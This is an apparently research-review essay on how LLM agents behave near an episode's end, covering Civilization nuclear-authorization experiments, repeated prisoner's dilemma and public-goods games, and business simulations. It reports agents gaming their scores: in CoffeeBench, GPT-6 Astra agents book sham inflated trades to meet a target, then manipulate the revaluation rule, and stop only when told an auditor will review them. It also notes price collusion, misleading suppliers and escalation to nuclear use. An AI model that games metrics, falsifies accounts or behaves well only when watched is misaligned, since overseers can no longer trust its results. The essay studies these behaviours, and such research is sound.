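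One of the 34 weights controls the use of nuclear weapons. At 0 the built-in AI may not use them, and at 100 it may use them whenever its tactical conditions are met. The default is 50. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reported 72 episodes in which a model raised this weight to 100, from 1,200 records of language models playing the game. Nuclear weapons were only one option among dozens in these games, whereas nuclear escalation is much more prominent in the crisis simulations by Kenneth Payne and by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues.

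For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues selected 130 moments at which a model had set the weight to at least 80 or raised it by at least 10. They returned to the point just before each decision and gave it to 13 models, three times for each version of the prompt. There were eight versions, because each of three changes could be on or off (a 2 × 2 × 2 design):

- The ethical prompt tells the model to consider the "ETHICAL IMPACT" of its decisions and mentions the catastrophic harm that nuclear weapons can do to civilians, infrastructure and the environment. The researchers added the part about nuclear weapons because a general ethical instruction had little effect in early tests.
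- Rationale removal deletes the written reasons for earlier decisions, which normally carry over from one turn to the next. The prompt presents these as the model's own reasons, although a different model often wrote them.
- High-stakes framing addresses the model as the leader of a civilization and adds, "This is NOT A GAME: Your actions have real-world impacts." It also replaces many of the gaming terms in the prompt.

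Each change affected less than 1% of a prompt that averaged about 50,000 tokens. The experiment produced 40,204 usable decisions.

With the original prompt, the average increase in the authorization weight ranged from 0.4 to 7.4 points across models. The ethical prompt lowered the result by 9.5 points on average, and rationale removal lowered it by 7.1. Using both lowered it by a further 12.5. High-stakes framing had no reliable average effect by itself. None of the versions reliably prevented escalation. Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.7 responded only to rationale removal.

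A reduction of 9.5 points would take a weight of 80 to about 70, still well above the default. In ten of the 13 models, the reduction is also smaller than the random variation in individual decisions, measured as the average standard deviation across three runs of the same prompt. The effect is clear over thousands of replays, but it would be hard to rely on for any one decision.

The result for rationale removal matters because the deleted text contained no facts about the game that a model needed. The position, the routes to victory and the time remaining stayed the same. Some of the escalation therefore seems to come from continuing an earlier line of argument rather than from how a model values the future. For most models, removing the rationales also made talk of crisis and urgency less common.

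### The reasons models gave

Chen and colleagues also studied the models' reasoning trails, which are the text a model produces before it acts. With the original prompt, only 15 of 5,070 trails (0.3%) contained explicitly ethical terms. The share rose to 29% with the ethical prompt and 48.5% with both the ethical prompt and rationale removal.

They then had a group of language models label the reasons in a sample of 880 trails that did contain such terms, all from runs with the ethical prompt. The labels agreed fairly well with a human's on a test set (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the estimated frequency of some of these reasons and the change in authorization associated with each. The third column gives the change with the other reasons held constant, and the fourth gives it for each reason considered separately.

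| Reason in the trail | Frequency | Change, other reasons held constant | Change, considered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the ethical prompt as an order | 13.6% | −29.7 | −21.9 |
| Treats the ethical prompt as a constraint | 67.4% | −14.0 | −8.9 |
| Nuclear use would be counterproductive to victory | 3.9% | −23.1 | −32.8 |
| Conventional forces are enough | 12.5% | −10.1 | −13.1 |
| Diplomatic costs | 11.5% | −0.9 (unclear) | −2.0 (unclear) |
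| Collateral damage | 2.4% | +13.5 (unclear) | +16.6 (unclear) |
| Risk of retaliation | 2.0% | +6.6 (unclear) | +3.6 (unclear) |
| Critical situation | 39.2% | +21.0 | +27.9 |

"Unclear" means that the data can't distinguish the change from zero.

The low figures for collateral damage and retaliation understate how much the models thought about consequences. The researchers counted collateral damage only when a trail discussed specific consequences in its own terms, not when it repeated the prompt's warning, and retaliation only when a trail mentioned a specific threat from an opponent. About four in five trails treated the ethical prompt as either an order or a constraint, so the models did consider the harm, mostly because the prompt had brought it up. However, the sample includes only trails with ethical terms in them, and there were almost none of these without the ethical prompt.

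Models authorized nuclear weapons much less often when they argued that the weapons would get in the way of winning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models act ethically mainly when it also serves their strategic interests, and compare this to ethical egoism, the view that people ought to do what is best for themselves. The table only partly supports this, because models also held back when they treated the ethical prompt as an order. With the other reasons held constant, treating the prompt as an order was associated with an even larger reduction, and it was more than three times as common as the argument about winning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell moral judgment apart from following instructions.

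These are also correlations, some based on very few trails: 3.9% of the 880 trails is about 34, and 2.4% is about 21. A model's written reasoning may not show what determined its choice.

### "It's only a game"

Some models justified using nuclear weapons by pointing out that they were playing a game. In one trail, a model called their use abhorrent in the real world but added that "in game terms, it's a legitimate tactic". The ethical prompt raised the average share of trails that referred to games or simulations from 2.3% to 12.1%. Chen and colleagues give two figures for the share of coded trails that used the game as a justification, 16.1% in one passage and 13.2% in another. Considered alone, this justification was associated with 12.7 points more authorization, but the association disappeared when the other reasons were held constant.

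The justification may well be right, since nobody lives in the simulated cities or has to clean up the fallout after the game ends. A model that produces this justification might be careful in a world that continued.

In the high-stakes framing, the model is told that its decisions have consequences outside the game. If the models escalated only because nothing was at stake, this should have made them more cautious, but on average it didn't. They may not have believed it, though. The framing roughly halved the odds that a coded trail would use the game as a justification, but some models still used it, and the rest of the prompt was full of details from Civilization. A model that gives real harm no weight and a model that doesn't believe the harm is real would both ignore the framing, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

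For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the high-stakes framing even seemed to backfire. The ethical prompt alone lowered its authorization by 22.5 points from the starting level, but with the framing added, the drop was only 3.1 points. Its reasoning also contained ethical terms less often. Chen and colleagues did not determine the cause, which is harder to investigate because they had access only to summaries of this model's reasoning.

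### What the end of the game explains

End-of-episode myopia explains only why a model ignores harm that would come after the game ends. Much of the damage from a nuclear weapon in Civilization V comes before then. The weapon kills population and destroys improvements to the land, the fallout takes a long time to clear, and other players may turn against whoever used it. A model that ignores these effects with a hundred turns to go may have misjudged how much they would hurt its chances of winning. Or it may have judged correctly that they wouldn't affect who wins, in which case they are side effects that the goal leaves out.

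Some models referred to the game's approaching end. One planned to capture Vienna within eight turns, before Austria could win by diplomacy, and lowered its authorization from 95 to 90. Another wrote that the game might end soon and raised its authorization from 80 to 85. These are individual examples, and the "critical situation" label doesn't isolate the effect of an approaching end, because it combines time pressure with threats to survival and overwhelming enemies.

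A better test would replay the same positions with different numbers of turns remaining. Half of the prompts could also say that another player would take over the world after the game. Chen and colleagues varied neither. If authorization rose as the end approached, but much less when someone else would inherit the world, that would be good evidence of end-of-episode myopia.

Their measure also captures nuclear strikes only indirectly. The model sets a weight for using nuclear weapons, and the built-in AI launches one only if its own conditions are met. A separate weight controls how strongly a player favors building nuclear weapons, and in one game a model set that to 70 as a deterrent while lowering authorization to use them to 10. About half of the coded trails mentioned deterrence. Each replay also stops after one decision, so we don't know whether a model would have reversed its decision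 on the next turn. Because the researchers chose moments when a model had already escalated, the results don't show how often models escalate in ordinary play.

The choice of remedy depends partly on whether the harm comes during the game or after it. A longer game would give fallout more time to affect who wins, but the agent would still have no incentive to avoid fallout that didn't. To give it one, a designer could penalize ruined cities and contaminated land in the final position, much as KataGo adds a term for points, but would have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of damage.

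### The other CivBench

A separate project, also called CivBench, uses Civilization VI and doesn't measure nuclear authorization. It grew out of software by Liam Wilkinson, who works on AI for governments at the Tony Blair Institute. The language model controls individual units and cities itself, using 76 software tools. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) report that the models won three of 23 full games against the built-in AI.

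Wilkinson, writing as LiamWilko, describes in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* an agent that was doing well but failed to notice that France was close to a cultural victory. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices to stop France, but France won anyway. The agent was trying to avoid losing, so we can learn little from the story about how it valued the world after the game.

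It does illustrate the problem this benchmark was built to study. In Civilization VI, the agent gets most information only if it asks for it. The instructions advised agents to check every player's progress toward victory every 20 turns, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of their 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but the agent made none in those last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues also found that agents often failed to carry out their own short-term plans. If partly completed actions count as half, the models carried out between 48% and 66% of their planned actions within ten turns.

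An agent can therefore neglect a consequence because it didn't look, even when that consequence counts fully toward its score. More frequent checks might not have saved these games, and Andrews and colleagues don't claim they would have. But to show that an agent gives no weight to later harm, a researcher should first make sure the agent knew about the harm. The Civilization V experiment is easier to interpret in this respect because its models received a report on the state of the game with every prompt.

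The tools for Civilization VI also let an agent load an earlier saved game, which gives it little reason to avoid a bad result it can undo. The standard selection of runs in the public *civ6-mcp* dataset (Wilkinson, 2026) excludes those in which the agent loaded an earlier save.

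## Language models in the last round of a repeated game

Chen and colleagues replayed their Civilization games without changing how many turns were left, so they couldn't tell whether models behave differently near the end. Economists have studied this question for decades with much smaller games, in which the same players know they will meet for, say, ten rounds. They call a change in behavior in the last round or rounds an end-game effect. In 2025 and 2026 several groups ran such games with language models, and their results seem to conflict. Some models betrayed their partners in the final round, while others played it like any other round.

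### Why cooperation unravels from the end

The standard game is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds, and each wants only points. In round ten, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, and the other player has no later round in which to retaliate. So both defect. In round nine, each player knows the other will defect in round ten regardless, so cooperating now gains nothing later, and both defect again. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. The players end up with 10 points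 each, instead of the 30 each would get if both cooperated in every round.

A self-interested player who knows the game ends after round ten has reason to defect in that round. The same reasoning supports defecting in round one only if the player also expects the other to reason backward from round ten to round one. If cooperation holds for nine rounds and drops in the tenth, the player was probably cooperating for the sake of later rounds. Defecting in round ten isn't a mistake for such a player, because nothing in the game follows it.

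### When an uncertain end sustains cooperation

Now suppose that nobody knows which round will be the last. After each round, another follows with probability $\delta$ (delta), the continuation probability. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ the payoff for mutual cooperation and $P$ the payoff for mutual defection. A player who always cooperates can expect

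$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

and a player who defects straight away gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round:

$$T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both plans are worth 6 points. A bigger temptation raises the threshold. If defecting alone earned 9 points, the threshold would be 6/8, or 0.75.

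Above the threshold, cooperation can last but isn't guaranteed. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change, however likely the next round is, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

People cooperate less when they know when a game will end, but still more than theory predicts. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reproduces figures from a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, which compared games that ended at random with games that ended after a fixed number of rounds, with the same expected length. When the expected length was four rounds, people cooperated 38% of the time if the end was random and 21% if they knew there would be exactly four rounds. When it was two rounds, the figures were 27% and 10%. In the final round of games with a known length, where backward induction predicts no cooperation, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the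 time, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

Zheng and colleagues ran the same design on six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models also cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they adjusted less than people did to changes in the game.

### Eight periods and a shared store

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) tested 540 agents built on three models. Groups of four drew on a shared store of materials that partly refilled after each period. For eight periods, each agent decided how much to withdraw, up to 36 units.

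In one version, the instructions described the payoffs, but nothing carried over between periods. In another, each agent had a reserve that started at 50 units. Its withdrawals went into the reserve, an operating cost of 20 came out every period, and an agent whose reserve ran out left the game for good. Operating costs over eight periods came to 160 units, so an agent had to withdraw at least 110 in total, an average of 13.75 per period, to survive.

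When the payoffs were only described, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 17.7 units more in the final period than its average in the middle of the game, and Llama 4 Maverick withdrew 9.2 more. When the agents had a reserve to maintain, the increases were 6.0 for Claude and 0.6 for Llama, though Llama's could easily be chance. Withdrawals by Amazon's Nova Pro instead fell gradually over the game when payoffs were only described, and rose slowly when it had a reserve.

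Downes and colleagues conclude that Claude followed a cooperative script while it made sense and dropped it when there was no future to save for. They think the reserve reduced the jump because agents still had to stay solvent in the last period.

However, the agents' interests never conflicted. Agents received everything they requested, even when the store was empty, and its level affected nobody's payoff. The store couldn't collapse, because it always refilled to 30 units when empty. An agent that took the maximum in period eight harmed no one, although the instructions gave it reason to think it would.

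The effect of the reserve is also hard to interpret. The version with a reserve added a running balance, new arithmetic, feedback every period and the threat of removal all at once. Downes and colleagues say they would need another version, with the same balance but no removal, to separate their effects. Another problem with their explanation is that the reserve punishes agents only for taking too little, which gives them no obvious reason to hold back in the last period.

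The final-period figures come from exploratory analysis, because the main hypotheses the researchers fixed in advance concerned a questionnaire that the agents answered after the game. The error estimates are also too small, because they don't account for the influence that agents in the same group have on one another. Claude's jump of 17.7 units is about 16 times its estimated error, so it would probably still be statistically significant after a correction. The jump is good evidence that Claude took the number of remaining periods into account, but little evidence of whether Claude would hurt others because the end was near.

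### Collapse in some models, no change in others

Two other experiments used a public goods game. Each player decides how much to put in a common pot, which then grows and is shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own money while the others pay in.

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three agents played a ten-round game and knew its length in advance. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. Roughly 40% to 60% of agents contributed in the early rounds, but contributions collapsed by the end. The agents also chose the same action more often as the game went on, converging on keeping their money.

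Backward induction could explain this, but so could players who contribute only while others do. Such players stop once somebody free-rides, however many rounds are left. Contributions did begin to fall well before the last rounds, and in Vietnamese they often fell steeply near the start. Huynh and colleagues had no games with an unknown end to compare, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

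In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared prompts that said a game would last ten rounds with prompts that said there was an 80% chance of another round after each one. Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of reasoning about others they go through. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and so on. Teo tested versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Four agents each received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot paid each of them 0.4 tokens.

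The continuation condition applies here too. An agent earns 44 tokens if it alone keeps everything, 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. The threshold is 12/24, or 0.5 again, and the 80% chance of continuing is well above it. The largest model, trained to follow instructions, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the end was uncertain than when it was known. But when Teo added a line saying that this was the final round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. The smaller models' contributions did not depend on whether the end was known or uncertain.

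Teo concludes that the large model recognizes which kind of game it is in and responds to that, rather than reasoning backward from the last round. The result covers one family of fairly old models, and the prompts asked for only a number, which left the models little room to work through that reasoning.

The widest comparison comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models on 38 games. The prompts stated the total number of rounds, and the main prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs given above. In ten-round games of cooperation, three models behaved in completely different ways:

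| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine, then fell to zero in round ten. The wording of its written reasoning also changed, from "trust" and "reputation" to words like "strategic". Game theorists explain cooperating this long by noting that if the other player might return cooperation, a player benefits from keeping a good reputation until there are no later rounds in which it could help.

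Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to this choice. A third possibility is that Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 99% because its opponents defected, not because the game was ending. In the same data, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. It played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, those two rates alone would give 57% cooperation in round ten. Even so, a model that still returns cooperation in round ten behaves very differently from one that never does.

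In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) report a more gradual change in Gemini agents acting as competing firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the profit per unit. The agents learned to produce 3.75 each, which maximized their joint profit. In one ten-round run, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and output reached 5.25 in the last round, the most profitable response to a rival producing 4.5.

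### Tournaments with different chances of another round

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which language models and classic strategies, such as copying the opponent's previous move, played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a 10%, 25% or 75% chance, depending on the tournament, that the match would end after each round, and never announced a last round. The continuation probability was above the threshold of 0.5 only in the 10% and 25% tournaments.

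The table shows what each plan is worth against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection, and how often two models cooperated:

| Chance of another round | Value of cooperating throughout | Value of defecting at once | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behavior fits well with giving no weight to what happens after the episode ends. GPT-4o mini, however, cooperated most when it had the least reason to. In one explanation, it wrote that the match had a 75% chance of ending, but that it would cooperate to build trust in case the match continued.

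Payne and Alloui-Cros also looked at whether the models' explanations mentioned how long the match might last. When the chance of the match ending was 25%, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the sampled moves whose explanations mentioned this, and in 82% of the others. When the chance was 10%, mentioning this made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if thinking about the future discourages cooperation only when the future is short.

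Each tournament ran only once, though a change from 77% to 2% is hard to explain by chance. After each of a tournament's five phases, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones disappeared, so the opponents changed as well as the odds. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared.

### What could reconcile these results

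The choice of model explains a lot of the disagreement. Under the same rules, Affonso found a sharp drop in cooperation, continued cooperation or constant defection, depending on the model, so there is no general answer to whether language models show an end-game effect. Size and training may both matter. Teo suggests that the models in Affonso's data can work backward from a known end because they are more capable than Qwen 2.5. But Claude Opus 4.6, which is also highly capable, often cooperated in the last round.

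Cooperation can also fail to drop in the last round for different reasons. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperates by round ten, so its cooperation has little room to fall. GPT-4o mini barely responds to the odds of another round, so it may not respond to a last round either. Some experiments also never told the models which round was the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and saw the current round number, but nothing about the total. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the prediction of constant defection. A later version corrects that comparison, because backward induction requires a known last round.

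Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 59% of the time in the last round of Affonso's games, but in the experiment by Downes and colleagues it withdrew much more material from a store in the last period than before. These results are compatible if the model gives weight to the other players but none to what happens after the game. Cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma still gives the other player 3 points instead of 0 if they cooperate, or 5 instead of 1 if they defect. Leaving materials in the store after the last period helps nobody, because no one will come back for them.

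This is only a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways. As with the Civilization games, one could test it by telling half the groups that somebody else would take over afterwards, here four new agents whose payoffs would depend on the level of the store.

### Hiding or randomizing the end

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hiding when the game will end. Two agents decide in each period whether to attack. For each agent, the outcomes from best to worst are attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and holding back while the other attacks. The ranking is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the first attack ends the game. The setup is far simpler than the simulated nuclear crises in which researchers have looked for last-turn escalation.

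Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody attacked. In one version the agents knew this, and in the other they didn't know how many periods there would be. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of each version. All 80 games with a known end finished in an attack, compared with 65% of those with a hidden end. The versions differed only in what the agents knew about the end, so that must account for the higher attack rate.

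Hiding the end made attacks less common, but most games still ended in one. Nearly all of those attacks came in the first period, whereas agents who knew the end waited 1.7 periods on average. Letting the agents message each other, with the end still hidden, reduced the share of games that ended in an attack to 42.5%. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes for the agents without giving numerical values, so readers can't calculate how likely another period had to be to make restraint worthwhile.

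A hidden or random end works only while the agent believes that more rounds may follow. Real runs always have some limit, such as a budget of tokens or money. Payne and Alloui-Cros, for instance, limited every match to 30 rounds, but the prompt they describe gave only the odds of ending. If both players had known about the limit, backward induction could have started at round 30. An agent might also guess the limit from the round number, or from training data that describes many ten-round experiments. Pardo and colleagues warned of similar clues in their time-limited tasks.

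For future rewards to sustain cooperation, an agent has to consider later rounds when it chooses its move. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analyzes agents that predict the opponent's next move and pick the best response for that round alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, that response is always to defect, whether or not the agent knows which round is last. Such agents can't in general sustain cooperation of this kind, even in a game that never ends. Agents that compare whole plans for the rest of the game can, and Kang found the same difference in simulations with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

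Withholding the number of rounds also has drawbacks. When Yao and colleagues left it out, their agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the results became unstable. And an agent with a real deadline does better if it knows how much time is left, as in Queue of Cars.

An uncertain end protects only the players, even if it works perfectly. It works because a player who suffers from a defection can retaliate, and the continuation condition contains only three payoffs, all of them the players'. If each round of mutual cooperation also took 10 points from a bystander, the threshold would still be 0.5, and the bystander would have no move with which to retaliate.

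Sometimes cooperation between firms harms their customers. In the game that Yao and colleagues used, we can treat the market price as 15 minus the two firms' total output. The firms produce 5 units each if they compete, which makes the price 5, but only 3.75 each if they cooperate, which raises it to 7.5. Customers therefore benefit when cooperation breaks down in the last round. If ending the game at random kept the firms cooperating, customers would pay 50% more.

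## Simulated businesses scored on the final balance

The firms in Yao and colleagues' game decided only how much to produce each round. In other simulations, an agent runs a whole business for months and is scored on what the business holds on the last day. Whether the agent has any reason to leave the business in good shape depends on which holdings the score counts.

### From net worth to cash

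In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for 365 simulated days. It orders stock, sets prices, pays a daily fee, and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, and customers who want refunds. According to the research group Epoch AI, the headline score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

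The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) scored agents on net worth, which was the sum of cash in hand, cash still inside the machine, and unsold products at the wholesale price the agent had paid. Counting unsold products is a form of terminal-state valuation, and Vending-Bench 2 dropped it. Original runs stopped after 2,000 messages, so the number of simulated days varied, and the longest run lasted 222 days. Vending-Bench 2 has a fixed last day, which is easier to plan for.

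Suppose an agent spends $100 on stock late in the year and sells half of it for $75 before the year ends. Its cash falls by $25, but its net worth rises by $25 because the unsold half is counted at its cost of $50. If the next person to run the machine could sell that half for another $75, the order would make a total profit of $50. A score based on cash counts this order as a loss, and a score based on net worth counts only half of the profit.

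More generally, suppose the stock costs $c$, would eventually sell for $p$, and a fraction $f$ of it sells before the end. The order then changes the two scores by

$$\Delta_{\text{cash}} = fp - c \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{net worth}} = f(p - c)$$

In the example, $p$ is 1.5 times $c$, so an agent scored on cash should place the order only if it expects to sell more than two-thirds of the stock in time. An agent scored on net worth gains from any sale and loses nothing if it sells none of the stock.

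In the original benchmark, the two best models had five runs each, and only one of those ten runs finished with more cash than the agent started with. The highest net worth came from a different run, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking it from storage, so its stockpile grew. Backlund and Petersson regard this as a sign of mismanagement, but the score didn't penalize it, because every surplus item counted at full cost.

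### What each rule rewards in the last week

The table compares four decisions an agent might make just before the episode ends. The amounts are invented, and each shows the difference from not making that decision. The last column adds the consequences for whoever runs the business afterwards.

| Decision | Final cash | Net worth, stock at cost | Including later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order stock for 100 and sell half of it for 75 | −25 | +25 | +50 |
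| Sell stock that cost 50 for only 30, when it would fetch 75 next month | +30 | −20 | −45 |
| Leave a refund of 20 unpaid | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Bully a supplier into a discount of 20, after which it charges 60 more next year | +20 | +20 | −40 |

Net worth changes in the right direction for the two decisions about stock, although it understates both effects. It's no better than cash for the refund and the supplier. The original formula adds up what the business owns without subtracting what it owes, so an unpaid refund looks like a gain. A designer could correct that by subtracting debts. Accounting for the supplier is harder, because someone would have to estimate the value of its goodwill.

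### A business with no natural end

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides long tasks for agents into those with a terminal state, such as fixing a bug in a program, and those without one, such as running a business.

Their own simulation gives an agent 100,000 yuan and lets it run up to four online stores at once during 2026. The score is the money the agent has when the simulation stops at the end of December. In Gymnasium's terms, this is a truncation, since the business could have carried on. But it is mostly scored as a termination. Unsold stock counts for nothing, and neither does a store's reputation, which took months to build and directly affects how much customers buy.

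E-Commerce Bench makes an exception for money on its way to or from the agent. The platform holds the payment for each order for nine days after the agent ships it. If only the bank balance counted, orders shipped in the last nine days would add nothing to the score, and the agent would have no reason to take them. The score therefore includes payments the platform is still holding. Customers also return some goods three to seven days after shipping, and the simulator deducts those refunds even when the goods would come back after the end of the year. Fan and colleagues note that this prevents an agent from escaping refunds by holding a fire sale at the end.

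Charging for late returns gives the agent a reason to consider some of what happens after its last action, without anyone having to guess at a value. But it gives the agent no reason to preserve unsold stock. An agent that closes a store can scrap the goods on its shelves for 10% of what it paid. In the earlier example, the unsold half cost 50. An agent trying only to maximize its final score should scrap those goods on the last day, which would add 5 to the score and destroy goods that would have sold for 75.

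### What agents do near the end

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how agents in these benchmarks change their behavior in the last few days. Such changes are unlikely to be visible in the headline scores. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about 63,000 dollars a year in Vending-Bench 2, so a few skipped orders or refunds in December would hardly affect the total.

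In E-Commerce Bench, the simulator cancels any order that the agent hasn't shipped within two days, and these cancellations cluster in the first and last two weeks of the year. An agent that stops shipping in December loses the sale and so lowers its own score. Perhaps some agents wrongly believed that payments due for release after the year wouldn't count, which would be a factual error rather than end-of-episode myopia.

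Other trends in the same data are even less informative. In the second half of the year, deals with fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of negotiations for 17 of the 18 models, and 16 models bargained worse. These figures compare whole halves of the year, and forgetting could explain them, because the system deletes an agent's oldest messages as its context fills up.

Earlier studies found agents colluding on prices and misleading suppliers in simulated businesses. This misconduct also doesn't settle whether agents disregard what happens after the episode ends, because an agent can profit from it early in the year as well as at the end.

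In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents manage a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with 1 million dollars and no customers, and are scored on their final cash. In a shortened version, the researchers told the agents to maximize their cash over 50 days. None of the models they tested finished with more cash than it started with.

The shortened run shows that these models struggled even with a short-term goal. It doesn't show whether they neglected the company's future, because the reported result is only the cash balance. An agent that invested in its product until day 50 and one that stopped all investment on day 40 could both have finished below 1 million. Comparing spending on days 41 to 50 in the two versions would be more useful, since those days come at the end of one run and near the start of the other. But the agents might have built different companies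 by day 41, so copying the same company and changing only the number of days left would be better.

The full-length runs contain one clearer sign of planning for the end. On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script to forecast its cash over the last five weeks. In the script, weekly spending on operations, which includes customer support, falls from 35,000 dollars to 7,000, while the customer base shrinks by only about a fifth under the central assumptions. Scoring on final cash rewards this kind of cut, because keeping customers happy can't raise the score once they have made their last payment before the deadline. However, this is a plan from a single run, and it doesn't show how much the agent actually spent.

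That run finished with 12.6 million dollars and still had customers. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run finished with 11.3 million but had no customers left by day 420. The score does not count remaining customers. Fable's may not have been worth much by then, since its script forecast that the company would roughly break even for the rest of the run.

### Profits that disappear after the deadline

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) goes back to valuing what is left at the end. In its simulation, six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days, and each tries to maximize its net income. The simulator uses accrual accounting, as most real companies do. It records a sale when the goods arrive, even if the buyer hasn't paid, and records the cost of stock only when the stock is sold or lost. Paying a supplier late therefore doesn't raise an agent's score.

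At the end, the simulator values leftover stock at its cost or its recent market price, whichever is lower. In the earlier example, the unsold half would count as 50 unless its market price was lower. If that price fell to 40, the stock would count as 40, and the agent's profit would drop from 25 to 15.

The researchers ran 30-day simulations with and without this final revaluation to see what it does. They told both roasters that the board demanded a net income of $8,000 and would replace them if they missed it. No model had earned that much in 30 days without a target.

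Without the revaluation, two GPT-6 Astra agents found a trick in all three of their runs. In one run, each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee, which had cost about 7 dollars, for 12,000 dollars. Each agent booked a profit of almost 12,000 dollars, and the kilogram it received stayed on its books as stock worth 12,000. Payment wasn't due for 90 days, so no money changed hands before the run ended.

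Neither firm was better off. If the simulation had continued, the two bills would have canceled out, and each firm would have been left with an ordinary kilogram of coffee valued at 12,000 dollars on its books. Unroasted coffee keeps for 60 days in this simulation, so the loss would have appeared within that time. The profit depended on the run ending first, and the agent that proposed the trade pointed out that no payment would fall due "in this cycle".

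The agents made this trade on day 7, so a researcher who looked for unusual behavior only in the last few days would have missed it. The trade also led one roaster to turn down real orders from both retailers on days 14 and 15, because roasting would have used up the overpriced coffee first.

With the revaluation, the trick mostly stopped working, because the simulator would write the coffee down to its market price. Sugiura and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra with four models, including another copy of itself, for three runs each. Inflated trades occurred in six of 12 runs without the revaluation and one of 12 with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never agreed to such a trade under either rule.

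The two GPT-6 Astra agents then exploited the way the simulator sets the market price. The simulator uses the median price of sales over the previous 14 days, ignoring trades between firms that have sold to each other. If there are no valid sales, it uses a fixed ceiling, which is 80 dollars a kilogram for roasted specialty coffee. The agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run. They then sold their stock to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed, so each sale made a profit on paper and the simulator didn't write down the value of any stock.

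The one-in-12 figure leaves out trades like these, because the researchers counted a trade as inflated only if the price was more than 1.5 times the most consumers would pay. The revaluation greatly reduced how much the agents could gain from a sham trade, but it gave them a new number to manipulate. KataGo's score term doesn't have this weakness, because a Go program can't change how the rules count points.

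### A warning about an audit

Another CoffeeBench experiment tested whether agents respond to events after the run. The target this time was 20,000 dollars of revenue, and two GPT-6 Astra agents again traded at inflated prices in all three runs. The researchers then added a warning to the prompt that an external auditor would review every transaction after the cycle and report any that weren't at a fair market price. The inflated trades stopped in all three runs.

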